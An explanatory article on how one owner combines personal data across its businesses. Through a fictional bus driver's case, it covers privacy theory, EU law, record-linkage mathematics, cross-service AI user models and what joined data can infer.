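# Combining personal data across one owner's businesses: what AI can infer from it, and what antitrust and privacy rulings can do about it

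## What is cross-context data fusion, and when does an inference harm someone?

Cross-context data fusion combines personal data that people gave in separate settings to draw new conclusions about them. Companies that own several consumer businesses are well placed to do it. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Google runs a search engine, a video site and a phone operating system, and has owned the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit since 2021. Amazon sells goods and doorbell cameras and, through One Medical, provides primary health care. Each service collects records for its own purposes, but the combined records can support conclusions about a person that no single service's records could.

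*Data combination* means bringing together personal data from different services. *Cross-use* means using personal data collected in one service to run or improve another service with the same owner. An *inference* is a statement about a person that a company derives from other data and that the person did not supply. Machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples, lets companies make inferences cheaply and in bulk. Competition and privacy authorities have begun to rule on which data a company may combine.

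### One person, three services

Ingrid, a fictional bus driver of 46, uses a messaging app, an online shop and a fitness watch. One company owns all three. The app encrypts her messages, so the company cannot read them, but its servers record which accounts she writes to and when. In March she writes twice to a cardiology clinic that takes bookings through the app. In the shop she buys a blood-pressure cuff and a low-salt cookbook. Her watch records that her resting pulse has climbed from 62 to 74 beats a minute since January and that she has had a run of short nights. It would be hard to infer much from any one of these records. People buy cuffs as presents, and a pulse can rise because of a cold or a change of shifts.

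The company links the three accounts by the phone number she gave to each, one of several methods it could use. A model trained on other customers then compares her combined record with those of people who have disclosed a heart condition, and estimates an 81 per cent probability that she has one. Software writes this estimate into her profile without anyone at the company reading it. In May she books a holiday, and the shop, which sells travel insurance at checkout, quotes her 95 euros for a policy that most customers her age get for 40 euros. Nobody has asked about her health, and she sees the price but not how a pulse reading affected it.

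### Context

A *context* is the setting in which a person gave information, with its own expectations about who may see that information and why. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of privacy based on this idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Even the article *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

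In this theory, a flow of information preserves privacy when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its context and violates privacy when it breaches them (Nissenbaum, 2019, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*). Privacy therefore has little to do with secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because the information goes where both of them expect it to go. A full statement of a norm specifies five values: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the *transmission principle*; examples are consent, confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion. For Ingrid's watch, the values are as follows.

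| | The flow Ingrid expects | The flow after the join |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ingrid | Ingrid |
| Sender | Ingrid, through the watch | The watch business |
| Recipient | The watch business, as provider of a fitness service | The shop, as seller of insurance |
| Type of information | Pulse and sleep | Probable heart condition |
| Transmission principle | She shares it to see her own readings | The owner reuses it under its general terms |

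Four of the five values have changed. The comparison also explains why an ordinary insurance form doesn't cause the same problem. A travel insurer may well ask applicants about heart conditions, and Ingrid would expect the question. The subject, recipient and type of information would be the same as in the right-hand column, but Ingrid would be the sender. She would know what she had disclosed, and she could correct it or choose another insurer.

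A breach of an established norm counts against a new flow but doesn't prove it wrong, since many new flows are beneficial. For example, the owner might notice that someone is ordering from Ingrid's shop account in one city while her watch is in another, and stop a fraud. Nissenbaum therefore starts with a presumption in favor of established norms, then compares the old and new flows by their effects on the interests of those affected, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the context itself. The last comparison can reveal reasons that a count of who gains and who loses would miss. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their health and sometimes other people's. If Ingrid learned how her premium was set, she might stop wearing the watch on bad days, when its readings would be most useful to her.

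The theory is weaker where norms have not had time to settle, as is arguably the case with fitness watches. Nissenbaum accepts that many data practices have no sensible precursor, and holds that one can assess a data flow directly against the same three considerations. She also concedes to critics that some norms may have lasted only because they suit the powerful.

Common ownership makes it harder to say when data has moved. If the recipient is simply "the company", nothing has moved, because the company had the pulse readings all along. Nissenbaum's answer is to define senders and recipients by the role in which they act, so an insurance seller and a fitness-tracking provider are different recipients even within one company. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth value, for *use*. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded, because one company can take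 over another and so obtain data that the two could not freely have shared.

### Aggregation

The type of information changed in Ingrid's case because the company combined several records. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), by law professor Daniel Solove, lists this as one of sixteen kinds of privacy problem and calls it *aggregation*. Open Rights Group's wiki summary of the article quotes the definition as gathering information about a person, through which "the whole becomes greater than the parts" and new facts emerge that the person did not expect anyone to know. Solove lists *secondary use*, the use of data for a purpose unrelated to the one the person agreed to, as a separate problem. If the shop had priced Ingrid's insurance on her pulse alone, that would have been secondary use without aggregation, but the company did both.

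Aggregation is a problem in its own right because it can occur even when nobody has disclosed a secret. According to Solove, many courts have followed a "secrecy paradigm", under which information is no longer private once others have seen it. The US Supreme Court departed from this view in 1989, when it recognised a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even though anyone could have found its separate entries in courthouse files.

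María Angel and Ryan Calo argued in 2024 that Solove's list of problems that society happens to recognise gives courts no principled way to decide what belongs on it. Solove's *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026) replies that strict definitions have done more damage, since courts dismiss real injuries that fall outside them. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), which surveyed 164 people about privacy incidents online, found a wide range of experiences that the list does not cover, which suggests that it is too short. For data fusion, the more serious limit is that aggregation happens in good joins, such as the fraud check on Ingrid's account, as well as bad ones. Solove's concept identifies what is new in a joined profile, but judging whether the company should have made that profile takes something like Nissenbaum's comparison of flows.

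### Exposure, misjudgement and exploitation

Suppose Ingrid does have an irregular heartbeat, as the 81 per cent figure indicates, and has told only her doctor and her sister. The wrong is then *exposure*, because the company now holds a true fact that she had chosen to keep from it.

Philosophers disagree about whether inferring something can itself be a wrong. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that it can. Judith Jarvis Thomson held in 1975 that people can give up a privacy right by accident, for instance by leaving a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson deny that anyone can waive a right unintentionally. On their view, people keep their right over information that others could infer from what they made public, if they did not know it could be inferred and would not have wanted it known. Ingrid's case is stronger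 than the ones they discuss, because she published nothing.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, takes the other side and defends the Inference Principle, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his main example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he concludes that Smith's are failing. Smith did not know that dialysis implied this and would rather Tom did not know about his kidneys. Mainz finds no violation because Tom obtained both premises legitimately and only reasoned from them, and he holds that the same is true of a machine-learning model. He adds that inferences are thoughts, and that thoughts alone violate no rights, though conduct that follows from them may.

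The argument about thoughts fits Tom better than it fits the company, because a field in a profile is a stored record that other software acts on. In Ingrid's case, software used it to set a price. The main argument is harder to dismiss, but it protects the owner only if the owner legitimately held every premise of the inference. Mainz accepts that companies have obtained much personal information illegitimately, and that someone who asks for facts while concealing what he can deduce from them may be guilty of deception. Ingrid gave her pulse data to a fitness service. The two sides would dispute whether she also gave it to an insurance seller with the same parent company, so they would be arguing about whether the data could be combined rather than about the inference.

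Now suppose that the figure is misleading. The clinic and the cuff were for Ingrid's father, and her pulse rose because she had moved to night shifts. The company has exposed nothing about her, and Mainz thinks it odd to say that a false belief about people violates their privacy. But Ingrid still pays the higher premium. This wrong is *misjudgement*, which concerns the quality of the statement and the weight others give it. Citron and Solove (2022) count it as a privacy harm because people can lose loans and jobs over errors in their files. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). It held that people whom a credit agency had falsely labelled as terrorists could sue only if the agency had passed their files to someone else. A profile that stays inside one owner's businesses may never meet that condition.

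Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that developers often take whatever data they have and fit them to a complicated idea such as political orientation, without first settling what the idea means or which data bear on it. This practice, which they call *conceptual overfitting*, is a reason to expect misjudgements. Some inferences also cannot be corrected. Ingrid can show that she does not have a heart condition today, but she cannot disprove a forecast that she will develop one. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) cover such cases in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, where they define "high-risk inferences" as those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and yet used in important decisions. Marketing labels are even harder to judge true or false. Nissenbaum's example is "Rural everlasting", which data brokers apply to older, less educated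 people of low net worth in the countryside. The label does not describe a natural group, but it can still determine who gets a discount.

*Exploitation* does not require any statement about Ingrid's health. The joined data might show that after a short night she buys without comparing prices, and the shop might raise its prices for her on those mornings. The wrong lies in the decision to use what the company has learned against the person who supplied the data, even if the pattern is accurate and no human ever learns of it. Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, puts such conduct at the centre of his account, defining objective privacy harm as the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Citron and Solove list manipulation among the harms to autonomy. Nissenbaum notes that a model can sort people by their vulnerabilities without attaching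 any concept to the groups, so an investigator who searched the profiles for a field marked "tired" might find none. A premium that reflects a real medical risk is more debatable, since insurers price risk openly and people with healthy hearts benefit.

### The legal terms

European rulings on these practices draw on two bodies of law. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is *consent*, a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a stated use. Another is *legitimate interest*, which lets a company use data without asking if it needs the data for a genuine purpose and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose. *Special-category data* reveal health, religion, political opinion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and similar matters. Companies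 may not process them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

That last rule depends on being able to tell sensitive data from other data. If a model could infer anything from anything, every shopping list would count as health data, and a separate category for sensitive data would serve no purpose. Engelmann and Nissenbaum think that premise grossly exaggerates what AI can do. They would keep the categories but want the law to also consider who receives the data and for what purpose.

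In competition law, a company has *dominance* when it has enough market power to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. EU law allows a company to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position. A *gatekeeper* is a very large platform company that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The designation lists the company's *core platform services*, such as a social network or a search engine, and imposes a fixed set of duties without the Commission having to prove an abuse.

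### Common ownership and data brokers

Suppose instead that three unrelated companies ran Ingrid's services. The shop could still try to learn about her heart from a data broker, a firm that gathers personal data from many sources and sells them. The shop would have to match the broker's records to its own customers by name, address or email, and some matches would be wrong or out of date. An owner with a shared login guesses less, because Ingrid identifies herself each time she opens the app, and it keeps receiving new data about her.

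One privacy policy can also cover all the services, so a single tap at sign-up stands in for several decisions. Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer policies would not fix this, because the consent model assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Ingrid could not have foreseen the insurance quote when she set up the watch. The shop may not have sold insurance then, and its owner may not yet have owned the watch business. Nissenbaum reports that almost all privacy policies allow the data to pass to a new owner in a takeover. In her own example, which is close to Ingrid's, a medical insurer acquires a fitness-tracking company's data and predicts the users' heart conditions.

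Rules written for data brokers usually apply when data is sold. Californians, for example, can tell a business to stop selling their data, but a transfer between two of its departments isn't a sale. The GDPR leaves less of a gap because it applies to any use of personal data, sold or not, though enforcement still depends on somebody finding out. A sale leaves a contract, an invoice and a second company whose staff know about it, and a journalist or researcher can sometimes buy the same dataset and examine it. When an owner combines its own datasets, the evidence is in its own logs.

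Ingrid does gain something from dealing with a single owner. She knows who makes her watch, but may never have heard of the brokers that hold her data. One request for a copy of her records could also, in principle, cover all three services. That request would help her with the insurance quote only if the company included the 81 per cent with the pulse readings.

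## How does one owner join data from several businesses?

Before a company can combine two records, it usually has to decide whether they belong to the same person, a step called *identity matching*. This was easy with Ingrid, the bus driver, because she had given the same phone number to the messaging app, the shop and the watch.

### Exact matching

*Exact matching* compares an identifier that should belong to one person, such as a login, an email address or a phone number. Software first puts the identifier into a standard form, for example by adding the country code to a phone number. It then often applies a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, so two departments can compare lists without showing each other the addresses. Hashing does little to protect Ingrid from being linked, because the matching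 is meant to link her records. Phone numbers are also few enough that anyone with the hashed list could hash every possible number and find hers.

Google doesn't need to match records across most of its services, because people use one account for Gmail, Maps, Photos and YouTube. Meta's apps have separate accounts, and in the EU Meta asks users to link them. According to the public summary of Meta's annual Digital Markets Act compliance report (Meta, 2026), people who add their Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp accounts to the same Accounts Center, a shared settings page, consent to Meta combining their data, while people who keep the accounts separate do not. Accounts Center has also served as a remedy in competition cases.

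An exact match can still attach data to the wrong person, because phone companies reissue old numbers and households share accounts. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's description of its personalised assistant, lists as a known problem that the assistant may mistake a relative's tastes for the user's when the two share a YouTube account.

### Probabilistic matching

Suppose Ingrid had opened her shop account years ago with a different phone number and an email address she has since abandoned. The company would have to match her records using details that many people share, such as her first name and postcode. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method for this in 1969, and national statistical agencies use it, according to *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023).

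The method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, use nicknames and mistype. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*.

Say the shop has 50 million accounts and one of them is Ingrid's. Before any comparison, the odds that a given account is hers are 1 to 50 million. The company then compares her watch account with one shop account, field by field:

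| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Odds of a match so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.00000002 to 1 | 0.000002% |
| First name | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.000018 to 1 | 0.002% |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.015 | 63 | 0.0011 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Postcode | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 1,800 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Device model | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 195 to 1 | 99.5% |

Counting people gives the same result. Among 50 million strangers, an average of 0.375 would share Ingrid's first name, birth year and postcode by chance. Her own account has a 0.77 probability of matching on all three, so the odds that a matching account is hers are about 2 to 1. Requiring the device model to match as well removes 99 in 100 of the matching strangers but only one in 20 of the true matches.

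A field that disagrees lowers the odds of a match, multiplying them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). If the shop had the wrong birth year for Ingrid and the other three fields agreed, the probability of a match would be about 14 per cent.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule then sorts the pairs with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold become links, those below the lower one become non-links, and the rest stay undecided. The company chooses how many false links and missed links it will tolerate, and the rule leaves as few pairs undecided as those limits allow, according to the survey *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). A shop that only wants to recommend cookbooks might accept matches that are 67 per cent likely to be right. Even if each match were 99.5 per cent likely to be right, a company that linked a million pairs would get about 5,000 wrong.

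Multiplying the ratios is valid only if agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely, both among pairs from two different people and among pairs from one person. Real data often break this independence assumption. First names go in and out of fashion, so two strangers called Ingrid are more likely to be the same age than two strangers picked at random. If 4.5 per cent of strangers with her name shared her birth year, instead of 1.5 per cent, the 67 per cent in the table would fall to 41 per cent. A father and son with the same name at the same address cause a similar error. The assumption can also fail among pairs from one person, because someone who deliberately gave the shop a false name has probably given it a false birth year too.

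Statisticians keep the assumption that fields agree independently of one another because they usually cannot estimate the full model without it, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016). Four fields can agree or disagree in 16 patterns, which gives 15 independent frequencies, but a model that allows every dependence between fields has 31 unknowns. Assuming independence cuts the unknowns to nine. The owner of several services can avoid the assumption by using data that a data broker may lack. Customers who use one login everywhere provide pairs of records known to belong to the same person, so the company can count how often each combination of fields agrees in those pairs. The counts will be misleading if people who avoid the shared login are also more careful about what they type.

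The method also treats each pair of records as independent of every other pair. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) calls this assumption, strictly speaking, untenable. If Ingrid's watch account matches two shop accounts, those two accounts probably match each other. Because the basic method ignores this, it can link one record to several others, so the software needs another rule to choose between them.

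### Record join

In a *record join*, the company links one person's records from several services into one profile with readable fields. Software can then add inferences to the profile, such as Ingrid's 81 per cent. Any employee or program with access can read the profile, and Ingrid could understand it too if the company gave her a full copy.

Meta uses data in this way for advertising on WhatsApp, though it does not publish how it stores the combined records. In June 2025 it announced ads in two parts of the app: Status, where users post updates that disappear after a day, and Channels, where organisations broadcast to followers. *WhatsApp is getting ads using personal data from Instagram and Facebook*, an article by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, described the ads as based on personal data from those two networks. Meta described a narrower use of that data. For every user, it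 would draw on country or city, language, the channels the person follows and how they respond to ads. Only for people who had added WhatsApp to Accounts Center would it also use Facebook and Instagram data, in the form of their ad preferences and information from across their Meta accounts. Meta did not itemise that information, so it is hard to tell from the outside how much of a person's Facebook history can influence an ad on WhatsApp. In March 2026 Meta was preparing to bring the ads to the EU. It stated that personal messages and calls would remain encrypted and that no ads would appear in private chats.

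Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see in its apps. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to select ads. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

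### Shared user model

A *shared user model* learns from behaviour in several services and describes each user by a list of numbers, called a vector. The South Korean company Naver, which owns a search engine and a shopping platform that share users, has documented one such model, CLUE, in detail. *Scaling Law for Recommendation Models* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2021) reports training CLUE on 5.3 billion searches and purchases that 11 million people made over two years.

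Software first describes every search and purchased product in words, because product codes differ between platforms but a pair of gloves has much the same name on all of them. One neural network turns each description into a vector. A second turns the sequence of a person's searches into one vector and the sequence of their purchases into another. Training adjusts the networks so that one person's two vectors are close together and different people's vectors are far apart.

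The model is therefore trained to match identities. Given one person's searches and the shopping histories of everyone in a batch, it must pick out that person's shopping history. If it assigns the right history a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1. In principle, a company without a shared login could use such a model to guess which accounts belong to the same person.

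Once trained, CLUE could produce a list of 2,160 numbers for each person, including people whose logs were not in its training data. The file for all users took up 153 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which implies about 35 million people. Cutting each person's list to 300 numbers made the results no worse.

A small additional network can take these vectors as input for each new task. Shin and colleagues tested them on services that had contributed no training data, including web comics, news, travel bookings and marketing messages. For web comics, the ranking score was 0.280, compared with 0.247 for the best rival model, while for news the gain was negligible. The model also worked on another company's marketplace, because it uses product names.

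A five-day live test on Naver's shopping site in November 2021 compared CLUE with a list that showed everyone the most popular items. CLUE raised click-through by 7.3 per cent overall. Among people who had done nothing on the service for a month, it raised click-through by 4.5 per cent, while a model built only for that task did worse than the popularity list. The vector let the shop tailor recommendations to people even when it had no recent records of them.

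How much history such a model needs is less clear. In the Naver experiments, more training data and longer histories kept improving the results. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026), which used payment and click records from the Chinese payment app Alipay, found that the gains flattened beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of behaviour. Naver's 11 million users are below that level, so the findings on the number of people are consistent. The findings on the length of the history are harder to reconcile, though differences between searching, shopping and paying may explain part of the disagreement.

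*Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, 2025) describes a model from Ant Group, Alipay's parent company, that produces a vector describing each customer. The company can write an instruction saying what the vector will be used for, and the model then filters out behaviour irrelevant to that purpose. The tests covered marketing, recommendation and predicting facts about users.

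Meta applies the same idea to advertising with its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which its engineers described in November 2025. Meta trains GEM on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts on Facebook and Instagram, then transfers what GEM has learned to the smaller models that select ads in each place. Responses to video ads on Instagram can therefore improve predictions about the Facebook feed. Meta credited GEM with 5 per cent more ad conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram and 3 per cent more on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025.

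If Ingrid asked for a copy of her data and received a vector of 2,160 numbers, nobody could tell by reading it that she may have a heart condition. But the company can extract traits from such vectors by training a small model on customers whose traits it knows. *One4all User Representation for Recommender Systems in E-commerce* (2021) describes an earlier shopping model by the same lead researchers at Naver. That model learned from 800 million purchase records, and one of the six tasks used to evaluate it was classifying customers by gender.

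### Run-time retrieval

In *run-time retrieval*, an AI assistant reads a user's data from several services while it answers a question, so the company does not have to build a joint profile in advance. Google launched a US test of a feature of this kind, Personal Intelligence, in its Gemini assistant on 14 January 2026 (Woodward 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

Venkatachary explains the process with a request for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model works out which personal details it needs, then searches recent emails for the trip and looks for past restaurant bookings to learn what the person likes. Part of this search compares texts by meaning, so it can find an email that shares no words with the question. The results must fit into the model's working memory. Gemini 3, the model in use at the launch, could take in a million tokens (words or parts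 of words) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. Software therefore selects and condenses the relevant pieces, a step Google calls *context packing*, and the model writes its answer from them.

The list of sources has grown since then. In November 2026, Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* listed email, calendar and files, Search and Maps, YouTube, contacts, photos, and the payment service Wallet, including details of linked bank accounts. Gemini may combine a user's face in photos with places and times to infer where the person has been and their relationships to other people in the pictures. On 23 November 2026, Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* that AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, could also connect to Wallet. Google Drive and the Gemini app were to follow within weeks,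 according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). AI Mode can read the financial information but cannot move money.

These connections are off until the user turns them on, but one permission can cover several services. In April 2026, a user who connected Gmail to Search also gave access to Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, according to Google's help page for Search. Google's March 2026 instructions told users to turn on face grouping and identify their own face before connecting Photos to Gemini. This step matches the user to a face, which a login alone cannot do.

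Google's reviewers, who include outside contractors, read a sample of the summaries, excerpts and inferences behind the answers users see. Google first detaches this material from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it. Until October 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new policy makes an exception for people who choose to open that content to other Google services that show personalised ads (Ghedin, 2026, *Blink and you missed it*).

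Google says it does not base ads directly on the inbox or photo library. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) reports that its help page nevertheless allows ads based on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search has drawn from them. Advertisers get no access to the inbox. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, points out that someone may be happy for Google to use a hotel booking to answer a question but unhappy for it to use the same booking to choose ads. Disconnecting an app does not necessarily erase what Google has already saved, so a record of even a brief retrieval can remain in the user's search history.

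### Pooled training set

A *pooled training set* combines text or images from several services without matching them by person. Training on it produces a general model, such as a chatbot, which may be open to anyone. The model learns mostly about language and the world, but models can memorise passages from their training data, and any user who found the right prompt could retrieve a memorised passage about Ingrid.

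Meta trains its generative models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, and extended this to the EU in May 2025. Google trains its generative models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from Gmail, Wallet and Photos when it answers a question, if the user has left a setting called Keep Activity on. It does not train them directly on the inbox, on Wallet or on the images in Photos. But a summary may be the email itself when the email is especially relevant or short, as a clinic's appointment confirmation typically is.

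This material has already passed through run-time retrieval, so one summary can contain facts from an email, a photo and a bank card. Google takes steps to reduce personal information before training, which lowers the risk that the model will repeat something about an identifiable person. But training still puts combined data from several services into a model that serves everyone, and how far the law can reach such a model is disputed.

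### Fusing data without moving the records

*Vertical federated learning* is one of two techniques that let a company combine information while the raw records stay where they are. Several parties that hold different facts about the same people train one model together. They first find the people they have in common, usually by matching encrypted identifiers. Each party then runs its own part of the model on its own data and shares only the result.

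Ingrid's three services could have reached their estimate this way. Suppose the model starts every customer at a score of −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 5 per cent. The messaging business computes an increase of 1.8 points from her contacts, the shop computes 1.25 from her purchases, and the watch business computes 1.4 from her pulse and sleep. Adding these to the starting score gives 1.45, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts to a probability of 81 per cent. The watch business has not shared any pulse readings, yet the insurance quote would be just as high as before.

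The partial results can leak information too. During training, the party that knows the true outcomes sends the others a signal for adjusting each person's score. In the simplest version, this signal is the predicted probability of a heart condition minus the outcome, which is 1 for people who have the condition and 0 for people who don't. The signal is negative for everyone with the condition and positive for everyone else, so a party that sees it learns the diagnosis. Encrypting the signals prevents this as long as no party can decrypt them alone. This protection is weaker when one company owns all the parties, because the same management may control every key.

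A *data clean room* is a computing environment where parties combine their datasets and may run only approved queries. Google's Ads Data Hub and Amazon Marketing Cloud are clean rooms that let advertisers analyse their own records alongside the platform's. The room matches the records internally and releases only totals for groups above a minimum size. An advertiser might learn that 12 of 51 customers who saw an ad later bought a blood-pressure cuff, but not who they were.

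Totals can still expose an individual. If the advertiser repeats the query for the same customers without Ingrid and the answer drops to 11, she is one of the buyers. Operators try to block such comparisons or add random noise to the results. Neither stops a business from learning a general pattern and applying it to its own customers. If the totals showed that people who buy cuffs and sleep badly make more insurance claims, the shop could find cuff buyers in its own order history and raise their premiums.

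## Why can joined data reveal more than its parts?

The company's model gave Ingrid an 81 per cent probability of having a heart condition, although none of her three services held a record that came close to showing one. One reason is that weak signals add up. Other facts show only when someone compares two records, and sometimes one business holds the information needed to interpret another's data.

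### Weak signals add up

Suppose a heart-rhythm disorder, rarer than Ingrid's condition, affects 1 in 100 of the company's customers, and each service holds one signal of it. A signal's strength is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the signal's rate among people with the disorder divided by its rate among people without it. The ratio *m*/*u* in identity matching is the same measure, applied to whether two records belong to one person.

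| Service | Signal | With the disorder | Without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging app | Writes to a cardiology clinic | 40% | 8% | 5 | 4.8% |
| Shop | Buys a blood-pressure cuff | 30% | 5% | 6 | 5.7% |
| Watch | Raised resting pulse | 60% | 15% | 4 | 3.9% |

Before any signal, the odds that a customer has the disorder are 1 to 99. A message to the clinic multiplies those odds by 5. Odds of 5 to 99 are a probability of 5 in 104, or 4.8 per cent. A customer with all three signals has odds of 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 to 99, or a probability of 55 per cent.

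Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 customers, 1,000 have the disorder, and 72 of those show all three signals. Of the 99,000 without it, about 59 show all three by chance. So 72 of the roughly 131 customers with all three signals have the disorder. The absence of signals is also informative, because a customer with none of the three has only a 0.2 per cent probability of having the disorder.

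Multiplying the ratios relies on the same independence assumption as identity matching. The clinic message and the cuff probably break it. Someone who looks after a sick parent may do both while perfectly healthy, and a patient may buy a cuff because the clinic recommended it. Suppose that a quarter of healthy people who write to the clinic buy a cuff, instead of 5 per cent, or that 60 per cent of patients who write to it do, instead of 30 per cent. The cuff's likelihood ratio then changes once the company knows about the message:

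| Who tends to do both | Cuff's ratio, given the message | Probability with all three signals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 6 | 55% |
| People without the disorder | 1.2 | 20% |
| People with the disorder | 12 | 71% |
| Both groups | 2.4 | 33% |

Correlation can therefore raise or lower the estimate. A model that ignored it and multiplied the ratios would give 55 per cent in all four cases. A model trained on joined records can learn the correct figure, because those records show how often the two signals occur together in each group.

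A simple model can add up weak signals. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, simulated wearable-sensor data and compared a small neural network with logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight and adds them up. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random affected person above a random unaffected one, where 0.5 is guessing. When all the sensors reflected one underlying cause, the network scored between 0.001 and 0.011 higher than logistic regression. When the outcome depended on particular combinations of readings, the network scored 0.034 higher with 360 simulated people and 0.043 higher with 1,440.

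### Some facts appear only in the combination

Suppose the company also runs Ingrid's calendar, which lists her shifts. Her rota puts her on days or nights with equal probability each week. In half of all weeks, whatever the rota says, she swaps shifts with a colleague and does not update the calendar. Her watch shows when she actually worked. The four kinds of week are equally common:

| Rota in the calendar | Work shown by the watch | Did she swap? |
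|---|---|---|
| Days | Days | No |
| Days | Nights | Yes |
| Nights | Days | Yes |
| Nights | Nights | No |

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Whether Ingrid swapped is just as uncertain, so there is one bit to learn. The rota alone provides 0 bits, because she swaps in half of her day weeks and half of her night weeks. The watch alone also provides 0 bits, for the same reason, but the rota and the watch together provide the whole bit.

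Let *S* be the swap, *A* the rota and *B* the watch. Then *S* = *A* xor *B*, where xor (exclusive or) means that *S* is true when exactly one of *A* and *B* is true. The information that *A* carries about *S* is *I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*), the uncertainty about *S* before learning *A* minus the average uncertainty left afterwards. Here *I*(*S*; *A*) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while *I*(*S*; *A*, *B*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

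Adding up separate evidence from the calendar and watch businesses would not reveal the swap. Both likelihood ratios are 1, so multiplying them leaves the odds unchanged. It would also fail if each business contributed a score, as Ingrid's services did when they trained a model without moving their records. The two weeks without a swap include one score for each rota and one for each watch reading, and so do the two weeks with a swap. The two pairs of weeks therefore have the same total, and no cut-off can separate them. The businesses would have to share more information than scores to be added together.

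*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides what two sources reveal about a third thing into *unique* information, which only one source has, *redundant* information, which both have, and *synergy*, which the sources provide only together. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that subtracting ordinary mutual information terms from one another cannot separate these parts. Researchers must first choose a definition of one of them, so figures based on different definitions may not be comparable.

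Pure synergy, where neither source reveals anything alone, is probably rare in records about people because it needs an exact balance. If Ingrid were rostered on nights in only one week in five and swapped in one week in ten, a watch reading showing night work would by itself raise the probability of a swap from 10 to 31 per cent. *HRIL* (2026) proposes a way to train models on synergistic data. It assumes pure synergy for simplicity and acknowledges that real data may mix it with overlap and with cues from single sources.

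Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, estimated the mixture in real datasets. Three of their results, in bits, show how much it varies:

| Data | Redundant | Unique to one source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Clips of people speaking, judged for sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Teenagers' typed text and keystroke timing, used to predict mood | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

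Sarcasm scores high because the words often contradict the way someone speaks them, much as Ingrid's rota contradicts her watch when she makes her swap. The mood result is the closest to consumer data, but it comes from only 17 teenagers. The estimates are also rough. The method behind the hospital and sarcasm figures found only 0.15 bits of synergy in artificial data that contained 0.56 bits and nothing else.

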